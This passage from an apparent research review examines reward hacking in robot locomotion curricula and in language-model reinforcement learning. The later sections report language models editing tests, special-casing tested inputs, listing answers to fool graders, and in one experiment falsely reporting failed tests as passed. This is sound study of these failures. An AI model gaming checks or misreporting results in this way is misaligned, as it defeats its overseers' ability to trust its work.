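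Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then minimizing the worst-case regret yields a policy that does so too. The proof requires every success to earn more than every failure, by a margin larger than the spread of rewards among successes or among failures. The office robot can earn from 0 to 100 points without arriving, and from B to about B + 100 if it arrives. The margin is B − 100, so the guarantee applies only if the bonus B is above 200. It therefore doesn't cover a reward under which circling earns more than arriving.

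### Errors in choosing goals

In the goal-generation experiments, Florensa and colleagues based most success-rate estimates on at most four attempts per goal, so the estimates were noisy. With four attempts, a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 means at least one success and at least one failure. If the agent's true success rate on a goal is 10%, it will fail all four attempts in 66% of cases, and the program will label the goal unsuitable. Even a goal with a true rate of 50% gets the wrong label one time in eight. The estimates were also slightly out of date, because they came from attempts made before the latest policy update. Labelling goals from three new attempts with the updated policy improved learning only slightly.

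A wrong label does not always remove a goal permanently, because the generator adds random noise to its proposals. A rejected goal can come back once the agent can reach its neighbours, but a goal with no suitable neighbours may not. Pappalardo and colleagues protect against this by drawing 10% of their training goals uniformly from the whole set. When they train on all 256 goals, with 64 draws per round, this uniform sampling alone selects each goal about once every 40 rounds.

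As long as the success check works, a goal that no policy can reach never produces a success, so the program never labels it suitable. But suppose a target lies behind a partition with no way round, and a faulty check records an arrival in three out of ten attempts because the robot happens to press against the right spot. The 30% success rate makes the target look ideal for training, so the program keeps it and drops a similar target where the check works properly. A filter based on success therefore keeps impossible goals on which a hack sometimes works. The same can happen when language-model developers select training tasks by pass rate.

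If a program learns to choose goals, it can also exploit its own reward. Pappalardo's search policy receives more reward for candidates with higher predicted difficulty, up to a maximum of 1, but the agent normally trains only on goals rated 0.9 or below. If all the candidates fall outside the bounds, the program picks one at random. The search policy could get the most reward by finding goals that are too hard to use, or ones whose difficulty the prediction network overestimates. That network learns only from goals the agent has practised, with one estimate for each, so these errors may persist. Pappalardo nonetheless got his best results with this search policy, so any exploitation did not outweigh its benefits.

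Florensa and colleagues tested another learned selector, which did worse. One policy, named Alice, proposes starting positions for another, named Bob. In a point-mass maze, Alice often got stuck proposing poor starts, and Bob learned very little.

### Changing the reward instead of the goals

A reward curriculum leaves the goals alone and changes the weights of the reward terms over time. Yokoyama and colleagues did this when they faded out their navigation robot's extra reward. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, worked in the other direction and added the auxiliary terms later. Their reward is

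(1 − w) × task reward + w × auxiliary reward,

where the auxiliary part covers things like saving energy and moving smoothly. They keep w at 0 until the task reward stops improving, then raise it gradually to a chosen value. They describe an agent that saves energy by standing still, without learning its task, as an example of reward hacking.

With a mobile robot, this raised the average success rate to 65.8%, from 52.4% when using the full reward from the beginning. On four tasks with a robot arm and w = 0.25, the average rose from 62.1% to 97.6%. The experiments used three training runs per setting. Freitag and colleagues note that an earlier study found a three-stage reward curriculum largely ineffective.

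Freitag and colleagues report reward as well as success, which helps distinguish reward hacking from failure to learn. On the arm tasks, the average full reward rose along with success, from 0.282 to 0.349, so the agents trained on the full reward from the beginning had missed a policy that would have earned more. In some other environments, the curriculum lowered the full reward. Freitag and colleagues say this happened mostly where the task reward was low and the agent exploited the auxiliary terms without learning the task, which fits the definition of reward hacking.

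At w = 0.75, success on the arm tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the curriculum. A simplified case suggests why. Suppose an agent doing the task earns 1 point of task reward per step and no auxiliary reward, while an agent standing still earns 1 point of auxiliary reward and no task reward. When w is above 0.5, standing still earns more total reward, so even an agent that has already learned the task does better by abandoning it.

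## Walking robots: which speeds and targets to command

Most walking robots learn to follow a commanded speed, a setup called velocity tracking. A person with a joystick, or a route planner, sets the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the policy determines how to move the legs. *AGILE* (2026), a training system for humanoids, uses velocity tracking as the baseline task on two robots. The goal consists of the three commanded speeds, and the goal distribution is the range from which training draws them. Speed is the task here, whereas for the office robot it was an auxiliary reward, so a robot told to walk forwards while turning is supposed to go in circles.

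### What a robot earns by ignoring a command

Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the MIT Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot that weighs 9 kilograms. Their tracking reward at each step is typical:

0.02 × exp(−|v − v*|² / σ₁) + 0.01 × exp(−(ω − ω*)² / σ₂)

Here v is the robot's horizontal velocity, ω is its turning rate, and the stars mark the commanded values. The constants σ₁ and σ₂ set how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If σ₁ is 0.25, a robot whose speed is off by 0.5 metres per second earns 37% of the first term, and one off by 1 metre per second earns 2%. Margolis and colleagues add nine penalties, for things like motor effort and jerky movement, and a small bonus for the time each foot spends in the air.

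Suppose the command is to run straight ahead at 4 metres per second. A robot that stands still earns almost none of the first term but all of the second, because it is not turning, as commanded. This gives it a third of the maximum tracking reward, and it incurs almost no penalties. If the command combines a sprint with a sharp turn, a robot that runs straight can earn up to two-thirds of the maximum.

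A robot that stands still when given a reachable command has failed to learn, since obeying usually earns more reward. But if the command is unreachable, ignoring all or part of it may be the best policy available.

### Commands that no policy can follow

A robot that runs at speed v while turning at rate ω needs a sideways acceleration of v × ω. Friction with the ground can supply at most μ × 9.8 metres per second squared, where μ is the friction coefficient. On ground with μ = 1, a robot running at 4 metres per second can therefore turn at no more than about 2.5 radians (140 degrees) per second. Margolis and colleagues varied μ between 0.05 and 4 in training, so the same commanded speed and turning rate could be reachable in one episode and unreachable in the next.

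Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, explain that a robot can't cross a gap in the floor at a constant speed, because it has to speed up before it jumps and inevitably slows down when it lands. Velocity tracking penalizes both changes. It also penalizes a robot for slowing down or stopping in front of a hazard, while a robot that holds its speed gets the full reward until it reaches the edge.

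Sudden changes of command cause a similar problem, since no robot can go from standing to sprinting instantly. *S-Cheetah* (2026), on a four-legged robot with a flexible spine, limits how quickly the commanded speed can rise. It also delays the command to turn until the robot is running steadily.

### Widening the range as tracking succeeds

When Margolis and colleagues drew commands evenly from the full range of ±4 metres per second and ±5 radians per second, the robot learned only to jitter in place. Most of these commands were reachable, so unreachable ones explain little of the failure. With a friction coefficient of 1, friction rules out about 16% of the range, and a robot trained with a curriculum later ran at 5.46 metres per second in the same simulator. Margolis and colleagues explain that an untrained robot's random movements rarely produce fast motion, so the reward stays close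 to zero for most commands.

Their curriculum starts with slow commands and expands from there:

1. Divide the commands into cells of 0.5 metres per second by 0.5 radians per second. Unlock the cells between −1 and 1 on both scales.
2. Draw a command from the unlocked cells and run an episode.
3. If the rewards for speed and turning both reach a fixed threshold, unlock the four neighbouring cells.
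4. Return to step 2.

A robot that manages 2 metres per second while turning at 1 radian per second will next be commanded to go 2.5 metres per second with the same turn, or to keep the same speed and turn at 1.5 radians per second. If friction were constant, the set of commands would stop growing one grid cell beyond what the robot can do. But friction varies, so a success on grippy ground can add a command that is impossible on ice.

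Margolis and colleagues compared this joint rule with a simpler curriculum that widens the ranges for speed and turning separately. Under the simpler rule, a robot that can sprint and spin on the spot soon gets commands to do both at once, many of them infeasible. The joint rule produced robots that followed a wider set of commands at every error tolerance when tested on the same commands. This is a fairly close test of removing unreachable commands, since the two curricula share a starting range and a reward. But the joint rule also holds back combinations that are reachable but hard.

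The researchers raised the command to 6 metres per second on a real floor. The robot averaged 3.8 metres per second across three separately trained policies, and the best policy sustained 3.9, a record for this robot. The robot couldn't reach the commanded speed but ran about as fast as it could, so an unreachable command given after training doesn't have to make a robot stall or loop.

#### Curricular hindsight learning

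*Learning Agility and Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Curricular Hindsight Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) divides training into ten stages. The top commanded speed rises by 0.3 metres per second per stage, from 0.8 to 3.5, and the range of directions widens from about 30 degrees either side to a full circle. After every 100,000 simulated steps, the program tests the policy on random commands. Training moves to the next stage if the average error is below 0.15 metres per second in speed and 0.25 radians in direction.

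The method also reuses experience, much as Andrychowicz and colleagues did with failed attempts. Each time it trains on a stored step, it replaces the command with a random one within 0.3 metres per second and 0.5 radians of the original, then recalculates the reward. A step recorded at a command of 1 metre per second can then help the robot learn to follow a command of 1.2 metres per second. Outdoors, the robot covered 5 metres in 1.45 seconds, or 3.45 metres per second, and turned at up to 3.2 radians per second.

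In simulation, without the method, tracking errors rose sharply above 3 metres per second. The curriculum of Margolis and colleagues also worked at high speeds, but was less accurate between 1 and 2 metres per second. It is hard to say why, because each new stage changes much more than the commands. Five penalties, including those for energy and motor effort, start at zero and grow with the stages. The simulator also adds rougher ground, heavier loads and stronger pushes. Standing still has less of an advantage early in training, when effort is not penalised. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the changing reward, as in the reward curriculum of Freitag and colleagues.

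Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *TransCurriculum*, add friction, load and terrain to the grid of commands, because a command can be reachable on one surface and not on another. A fast run on slippery ground then counts as a separate task from the same run on carpet. Their Unitree Go1 reached 4.1 metres per second on carpet. They compare this with the 3.9 that Margolis and colleagues reached, but the robots were different, so the difference can't be credited to the curriculum.

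### Command ranges for humanoids

Recent humanoid projects widen their range of commands in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) begins with a commanded speed of zero, so that the robot learns to balance on its skates before it moves. *SPRINT* (2026) compares training with and without a gradual increase in speed. Without the gradual increase, training became unstable, the robot's top speed dropped to 4.48 metres per second, and tracking errors rose sharply. These results support the claim about learning, but they don't measure reward hacking.

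Starting with slow speed commands doesn't rule out bad behaviour. *Contact-UAN* (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to run, starting with commands of at most 1 metre per second and widening them on a fixed schedule to 3 metres per second forwards. The designers still had to stop the robot from settling into a kneeling posture, so they ended the episode whenever its body dropped below half a metre.

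Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, give a clearer example of a robot that follows only part of its command. They trained a 1.8-metre-tall humanoid on speeds up to 5.5 metres per second, and in simulation it could then follow a command of 6.5. Turning at that speed was harder to teach. A sprinting robot's torso swings left and right with every stride, so its turning rate at any instant doesn't reliably show whether it is following a curve. With the usual reward for turning rate, a robot commanded to run in a circle of radius 18.6 metres held its speed but ran in a circle of radius 147 metres.

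The size of the reward may explain this. For an error of e radians per second, the turning reward is exp(−e²/0.49) − 0.1|e|. The command was to turn at 0.35 radians per second. If the torso didn't swing, obeying would earn 1 and running straight would earn 0.74. But if the turning rate swings smoothly by up to 1 radian per second either side of its average, both earn about 0.40, and running straight is the better option if turning takes any extra effort. Huang and colleagues don't report the rewards for this comparison, so it isn't certain that the robot was hacking its reward.

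Rewarding the direction of travel at speeds above 2 metres per second fixed the problem. The direction changes slowly because the sideways forces of successive strides largely cancel out. Given the same command, which had been close to reachable all along, the robot then ran in a circle of radius 24 metres and leaned into the turn.

#### A humanoid that would not turn on the spot

Huang and colleagues do report that another fault was rewarded. Part of the robot's reward came from a network that scored how closely its movements resembled recordings of people. When one network covered standing, turning, walking and running, the robot almost stopped turning on the spot. When commanded to turn at 0.6 radians per second, it turned at 0.08 and kept both feet on the ground 97% of the time. The network gave standing and turning similar scores, whichever was commanded.

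Turning correctly would still have earned slightly more, about 0.03 points per step, so this was a failure to learn rather than reward hacking. With a separate scoring network for each skill, the margin grew to between 0.10 and 0.12, and the robot turned at 0.59 radians per second. Here too, the command was reachable throughout.

### A place to reach before a deadline

Rudin and colleagues dropped speed commands altogether. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, receives a target between 1 and 5 metres away and the time remaining to get there. It can choose its own route and speed. An episode lasts 6 seconds, and the task reward is

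1 / (1 + d²),

where d is the distance to the target in metres. The robot receives it only during the last second. Standing on the target earns 1, and standing 3 metres away earns 0.1. Penalties for effort, collisions and hard footfalls apply throughout, but a robot that arrives in time can reduce them without losing any task reward. With velocity tracking it would have to trade one against the other.

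The program also rejects targets that overlap a hole or a high obstacle and draws new ones until every target is valid. This is a simple form of the goal restriction, although it checks only the target itself and not whether the robot can reach it. Rudin and colleagues didn't train a robot with the invalid targets left in.

They did compare the deadline with velocity tracking, and with a version that pays the position reward at every step. These are the hardest terrains that each robot crossed in at least 95% of simulated attempts:

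| Terrain | Speed command | Position, paid at every step | Position, paid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of a step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The robot with a speed command was commanded to walk at a constant 1 metre per second. A planner that varied the speed near the gap might have done better, but it would have needed information about how the robot jumps. Rewarding position at every step made the robot hurry, since the best policy was to arrive as soon as possible. Rudin and colleagues did not test that version on the real robot because the aggressive movements could have damaged the hardware.

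Zhang, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Locomotion on Risky Terrains*, used the same idea for stepping stones and narrow beams, and added a target for the direction the robot faces. They compared position targets with velocity tracking, keeping the other main parts of the method the same. Robots trained with position targets did far better than those trained to track velocity, whose average success rate fell below 90% once gaps made up more than about 40% of the ground and dropped quickly after that.

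### Lunging, waiting and other new faults

Deadlines can also be exploited. Rudin and colleagues report that if the final reward period is too short, the robot learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation the episode ends before the robot is penalized for falling, but a real robot would crash. They therefore made the reward period long enough that the robot has to stop at the target in a stable position.

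The robot also learned to wait until the last moment and then run, because discounting makes later penalties count for less. Suppose a walk takes 100 steps, with a penalty of 1 point per step and γ = 0.99. If the robot starts at once, the discounted penalties total about 63 points. If it waits for 150 steps first, they total about 14, and its task reward is unchanged as long as it still arrives before the reward period. Waiting therefore earned a higher discounted reward, even though every target had passed the validity check. To discourage this, Rudin and colleagues penalized the robot whenever it moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target.

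Zhang and colleagues used a similar penalty, with a limit of 0.2 metres per second. Neither version requires the robot to move towards the target, so in principle it could avoid the penalty by pacing back and forth, though neither group reports this. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for moving after arrival and, on the terrains they built for real tests, another for speeds above 1 metre per second. They also lengthened the episodes on those terrains to make the robot less aggressive. The longer episodes made the reward sparser, and they describe the tuning as tedious.

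Because the task reward comes so late, both groups got the untrained robot moving by also rewarding it for moving toward the target. The same kind of reward left the APEX humanoid going back and forth at the edge of a platform, but here it was temporary. Rudin and colleagues removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum, and Zhang and colleagues removed it after 150 rounds of training.

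Some faults came from the learning process. In every run, Rudin and colleagues' robot settled on one walking direction, which differed between runs, and turned round instead of walking backwards or sideways. Zhang and colleagues trained on mirrored copies of each recorded step, and their robot moved in all directions. They also found that when training began with wide beams and gradually narrowed them, the robot could learn a crawl that works only on wide beams. They replaced the wide beams with two rows of stepping stones that gradually merged into one.

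### What trials on real robots add

A simulated robot can use forces that the real robot can't produce. In Rudin and colleagues' simulator, the learned motor model allowed unrealistically high forces at top speed. They capped the forces before moving the policy to the real robot, which then jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed a 0.55-metre box. Huang and colleagues similarly needed an energy penalty to keep their humanoid within its motors' capacity.

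A command that is reachable in simulation may also turn out to be unreachable on hardware. The Mini Cheetah's top speed was about 30% lower on a real floor than in simulation. Margolis and colleagues say that the simulator may have overestimated the motors or the friction, or left out some of the physics, but they can't tell how much each contributed. A lower speed on hardware doesn't by itself show that the policy was exploiting the simulator.

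Researchers usually run few trials on real robots. Zhang and colleagues' robot crossed the beams in all five attempts, but a robot with a true success rate of 55% would do that about one time in twenty. On the stepping stones, it made eight clean crossings in ten attempts and recovered from a missed step in the other two. A motion-capture system tracked the robot throughout these trials, and an error of 5 centimetres in the robot's estimated position could make it fall. Huang and colleagues timed their humanoid at 7.14 metres per second over 100 metres, but the version they timed was 10 kilograms lighter than the one in their simulations.

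The successful robots also differ from their predecessors in several ways. Zhang and colleagues' beam policy combined position targets with a new terrain curriculum, a reward for unfamiliar states, mirrored data, earlier training on stepping stones and extra penalties. They removed some of these parts one at a time in simulation, but tested only the full combination in the five crossings on real beams.

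## Experiments on language models with tasks that are too hard or impossible

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model answers each task several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If a task is impossible, no honest answer can satisfy the grader, just as no attempt by a robot can reach a target inside a wall. The honest answers all get the same score, as the robot's attempts do, so any other source of reward determines how the model changes.

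The designer may have added such a reward on purpose, as with the office robot's speed reward. It can also come from a grader that accepts some wrong answers, like an arrival sensor that fires on the wrong side of a partition.

### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment with an added reward. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion adjustable parameters, for 100 steps per run. In one task, the model had to write about the benefits of exercise and satisfy nine checks. For example, the answer had to be exactly five sentences long, contain no commas or capital letters, and use the word "energy" at least twice. The reward was

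(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward,

where the visible reward came from the checks, and the hidden reward was 1 if the answer contained the word "silver" and 0 otherwise. The prompt never mentioned silver. Prime Intellect then changed how the checks counted towards the visible reward:

| What earned the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
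|---|---|---|
| Passing every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Passing the single easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| The average over all the checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| The average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the model could not do the visible task, but almost as fast when the task was trivial. It spread most slowly when the model could gradually improve at it.

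Prime Intellect explains this as competition between gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training step adjusts the network, and both rewards contribute to it. Suppose w is 0.2 and one of eight answers contains "silver". If every visible score is 0, that answer scores 0.2 and the others score 0, so training reinforces only that answer. If the visible scores vary, an answer that passes 90% of the checks without the word scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that passes 60% and contains the word scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68, so training favours the answer that does better on the checks. When every answer already passes, the visible scores again don't vary, so training favours the answer that contains the word.

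The account is incomplete, because variation in the visible scores adds noise but doesn't by itself weaken the average push towards the word. Over many batches, answers with the word still score 0.2 more on average than similar answers without it. The variation does weaken the push if the algorithm divides each answer's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the scores, as many algorithms for language models do. In the example, the answer with the word is 2.6 standard deviations above the average when all the visible scores are 0, but only about 1.7 above on average when the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.1.

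The account also doesn't explain the order of the last two rows. With all the checks, the visible reward improved more than with seven, yet the word also spread faster.

#### What the experiment says about reachable goals

A competent writer could satisfy all nine checks, so even the hardest setting was reachable in this report's sense, though it was beyond the model's current ability. Removing impossible tasks would have left all five settings in place, and the word took over at least half the answers in each. The results therefore support training on tasks within the model's current ability, and suggest removing trivial tasks as well as hopeless ones.

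Even that restriction only delayed the hack. Adding the word raises an answer's score by w at any difficulty, unless it makes the answer fail a check. Including the word therefore remains the best policy, much as circling does when the robot's bonus is too small.

In another run, Prime Intellect did make the word conflict with a check, by forbidding the letter "v". This helped the word spread. According to the company, this was because so many words contain a "v" that the visible reward soon stopped improving. The sizes of the rewards may also have mattered. If the visible reward is an average over ten checks and w is 0.2, breaking the new rule lowers the total reward by 0.08 points, while using the word adds 0.2.

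Training can reinforce only what the model sometimes does already, so the company also varied how common the rewarded word was. It asked for stories about an ancient forest, without the nine checks, and rewarded a different word in each run. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at under 0.2% and had reached 47.7%, still rising, when training stopped after 100 steps.

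#### Limits of the experiment

Prime Intellect planted this hack, and a model can add the word "silver" and still do the task. In the two easy settings, the model passed the required check and also added "silver", so it did essentially what was asked. The scoring rule changed along with the difficulty, so the table can't separate their effects. A larger model might also behave differently.

Prime Intellect reports one figure per setting and no repeat runs. In another of its experiments, a run with no extra instructions took 64 steps to reach half for the same word. If that run used the same checks as the 58-step run, two runs of one setting can differ by six steps, which is more than the gap between the two easy settings. The difference between 38 and 77 is harder to put down to chance. The company also sells model training, and the post promotes a programme of sponsored experiments on its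 platform.

### Harder problems with a loophole in the grader

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the effect of task difficulty when a model can hack the reward instead of solving the task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on programming problems. A program earned 3 points for passing its tests and half a point for compiling. A loophole in the environment let a program bypass the tests and still earn the 3 points.

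They ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time, and counted a run as reward hacking if answers that used the loophole outnumbered correct ones. When nothing detected or penalized hacks, 60% of runs on an easier set of problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 100% on a harder set. If difficulty made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would appear in about 9% of such comparisons, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

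The rewards explain why easier problems helped but weren't enough. A model that solves a problem with probability p earns an average of 3p points from honest attempts, while the loophole always earns 3. Easier problems narrow the gap, but it closes only when the model never fails. The condition is less strict for the office robot, because its arrival bonus can be worth more than circling.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

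Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built tasks that are impossible by design. They started from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains competition-style problems that need a single program, and SWE-bench asks for repairs to real software projects. Each task has a written specification and a set of tests. Zhong and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, alter the tests in one of two ways:

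- A one-off change replaces one expected result with a wrong one. If the specification implies that an input of 2 should give 4, the altered test demands 5.
- A conflicting change keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory one, so that the same input has to give both 4 and 5.

The researchers told the models to follow the specification, to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it, and not to edit the tests. Because the altered tests contradict the specification, a program can pass only by departing from the specification or tampering with the tests, so the pass rate measures how often a model takes a shortcut. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that the original correct repair and the unrepaired software both failed the altered tests. They dropped 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because either the repair or the unrepaired software passed. They couldn't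 run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others often left the tests unchanged and wrote programs that treated the tested cases specially.

Instructions had a large effect on the simpler tasks. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to implement the specification and pass all the tests, without telling it to stop if the tests were wrong, it passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With the strict instructions, it passed 1%. The strict instructions reduced the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

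The researchers also gave the models an honest way to end an impossible task, which was to flag it for a person to look at. With this option, GPT-5's rate of taking shortcuts on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

These figures come from models that had finished training. They don't show that impossible tasks during training cause reward hacking, because a model could have learned its shortcuts on tasks it could solve. They also don't show that removing impossible tasks from training would lower the rates.

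#### Repeated failure within one attempt

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, examined the internal activity of models working on impossible tasks. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They used the difference between the model's average internal activity on the two kinds of story as a signal that a task is going badly.

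In Qwen3.6-27B, this signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the model's internal activity over the ten turns before a shortcut, but hardly rose in runs without one. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal from the model's activity lowered the share of runs with a shortcut from 97% to 39%. The model still pointed out that the tests contradicted each other, but it submitted honest repairs for longer. On another task, adding the signal raised the share from 41% to 87%.

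Subtracting twice as much ended the shortcuts, but the model then misread its results, and in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported failed tests as passed. The signal also wasn't a reliable warning of shortcuts. In most of Qwen's honest runs, it reached the typical level for a shortcut at some point. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was as high in honest failures as in runs with shortcuts. The experiments on Qwen still suggest that repeated failure can itself make a trained model more likely to cheat, at least on the two tasks where Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues changed the signal.

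### Shortcuts on tasks that have a solution

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that models also take shortcuts on tasks that have honest solutions, so removing impossible tasks would not remove the problem. The models read descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and had to state a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple grader checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name, which contains no rule.

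To detect such lists, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and graded the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names doesn't. They gave each model 1,000 tasks across 20 levels of difficulty. In total, they counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones.

Difficulty alone doesn't account for these shortcuts. One small model, GPT-5 Nano, produced about three-quarters of them. GPT-4o took none, though it solved only 1% of the hardest tasks honestly. Every other model that, as far as Helff and colleagues could tell, had not undergone reinforcement learning with automatic graders also took none. Olmo 3 32B had undergone this training and took none either, though it solved only 2% of the hardest tasks. A later version with more of this training took 13 shortcuts.

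The researchers then trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model on the same tasks, one with the simple grader and the other with the stricter one. In the copy trained with the simple grader, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained with the stricter grader, the gap stayed near zero.

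This is the clearest evidence in language models that reachable goals don't prevent reward hacking. Every task had a solution, and a better grader removed the shortcuts without changing the tasks. But many of the tasks were probably beyond the model's current ability, since a finished Olmo model of the same size solved 30% of the easiest quarter and almost none of the harder half. So restricting training to tasks the model could sometimes solve might also have helped, but Helff and colleagues didn't test this. They ran each version once, on one kind of puzzle.

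#### Whether harder tasks always bring more shortcuts

Several benchmarks of trained models find that shortcuts become more common as honest work gets harder. The best controlled of these, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), kept the available shortcuts the same and made the honest solution longer, from a median of 12 tool calls to 23. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, but took them on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar rise for most of its five models on puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, though with only ten games per setting.

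Other experiments found the opposite. In *ImpossibleBench*, models took more shortcuts on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a complicated project, a model may need to understand much of the software even to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found less reward hacking on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and attributes this to the hacks being harder to carry out. The two sets of results are compatible if reward hacking depends on how difficult honest work is relative to the shortcut. Making a task harder would then increase reward hacking only if the shortcut stays easy.

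*BAITBENCH* (2026) also found relatively few hacks on its closest equivalent to an impossible task. The benchmark gives models prediction problems with an optional shortcut in the data. Judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts overall, but in 16.3% on a problem where the data contained nothing to learn. Part of the difference comes from the judging rule. Models often read the correct answers for that problem and used them to choose between solutions, but the judges didn't count this as hacking if the final solution performed no better than chance on new data.

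### Training that rewards shortcuts

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on impossible tasks before and after it learned to hack. They trained it on programming tasks whose tests it could pass by cheating, for 50 steps with 40 tasks per step and eight attempts per task. Its rate of shortcuts on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%, even though the model was instructed to stop if the tests were wrong.

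The researchers also trained versions of the model to follow written rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation, before putting them through the same training. These versions learned to take shortcuts too. As a control, they trained two of them on software repairs instead, with a grader that restored the original tests before scoring, so that editing the tests couldn't earn reward. These are the rates on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks afterwards:

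| Reasons given for the rules | After training with cheatable tests | After training with protected tests |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are the model's own because its written code says so | 52% | 0.5% |
| The rules serve a value that the model should hold | 13% | 6.4% |

The training tasks with loopholes were ordinary programming work, such as repairing bugs and solving competition problems. A model can therefore learn to take shortcuts on impossible tasks from training on solvable ones. The control isn't perfect, because it covered a narrower range of tasks and used a single training run per version. For the second version, the difference between 13% and 6.4% is also fairly small.

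Khursheed and colleagues also found a fault in *ImpossibleBench*. In 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones, the altered test file was broken in a way unrelated to the intended contradiction, so they excluded these tasks. Some of the passes that Zhong and colleagues counted may therefore have come from models that repaired a broken file, and the 2025 rates on SWE-bench could be somewhat too high.

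### Staying close to behaviour that people trust

Restricting goals leaves the model free to pursue whatever earns reward on the tasks that remain. Another kind of restriction limits how far training can move the policy from an existing one. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan base such a limit on the condition that a reward correlates with the designer's aim under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A policy trained to maximize average speed learned to block the slip roads, which let motorway traffic flow freely while other cars waited indefinitely.

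Let π₀ be the base policy, such as a model of human driving, and let r be the positive correlation between the specified and true rewards over the states and actions that π₀ visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the specified reward earns less true reward than π₀. This definition is narrower than Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability because it compares policies only with π₀.

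The method also needs a measure of distance between policies. Let μ(s, a) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and μ₀(s, a) the same share for π₀. The distance is

χ² = average of [μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a)] − 1,

where the average is over the states and actions that π visits. Suppose the base policy of a robot spends 1% of its time circling. For a policy that circles 2% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, χ² is about 0.01. For one that circles half the time it is about 24, and for one that always circles it is 99. If a policy does something that the base policy never does, the distance is infinite.

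Let J₁ be a policy's average reward per step under the specified reward, and J₂ the same under the true reward. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

[J₂(π) − J₂(π₀)] / σ₂ ≥ (1/r) × { [J₁(π) − J₁(π₀)] / σ₁ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) }.

The left side is the improvement in what the designer wants, which nobody can measure directly. The right side depends only on the specified reward, the correlation and the distance. If it is above zero, the policy is better than π₀ for the designer too. They therefore train the policy to maximize

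J₁(π) − σ₁ × √(1 − r²) × √χ².

If r is 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and the penalty for a policy that always circles is about 6 standard deviations of reward. The policy is worth adopting only if circling raises the specified reward by more than that. With a lower correlation the penalty is larger, because the specified reward is a poorer guide.

#### Why the penalty covers states as well as actions

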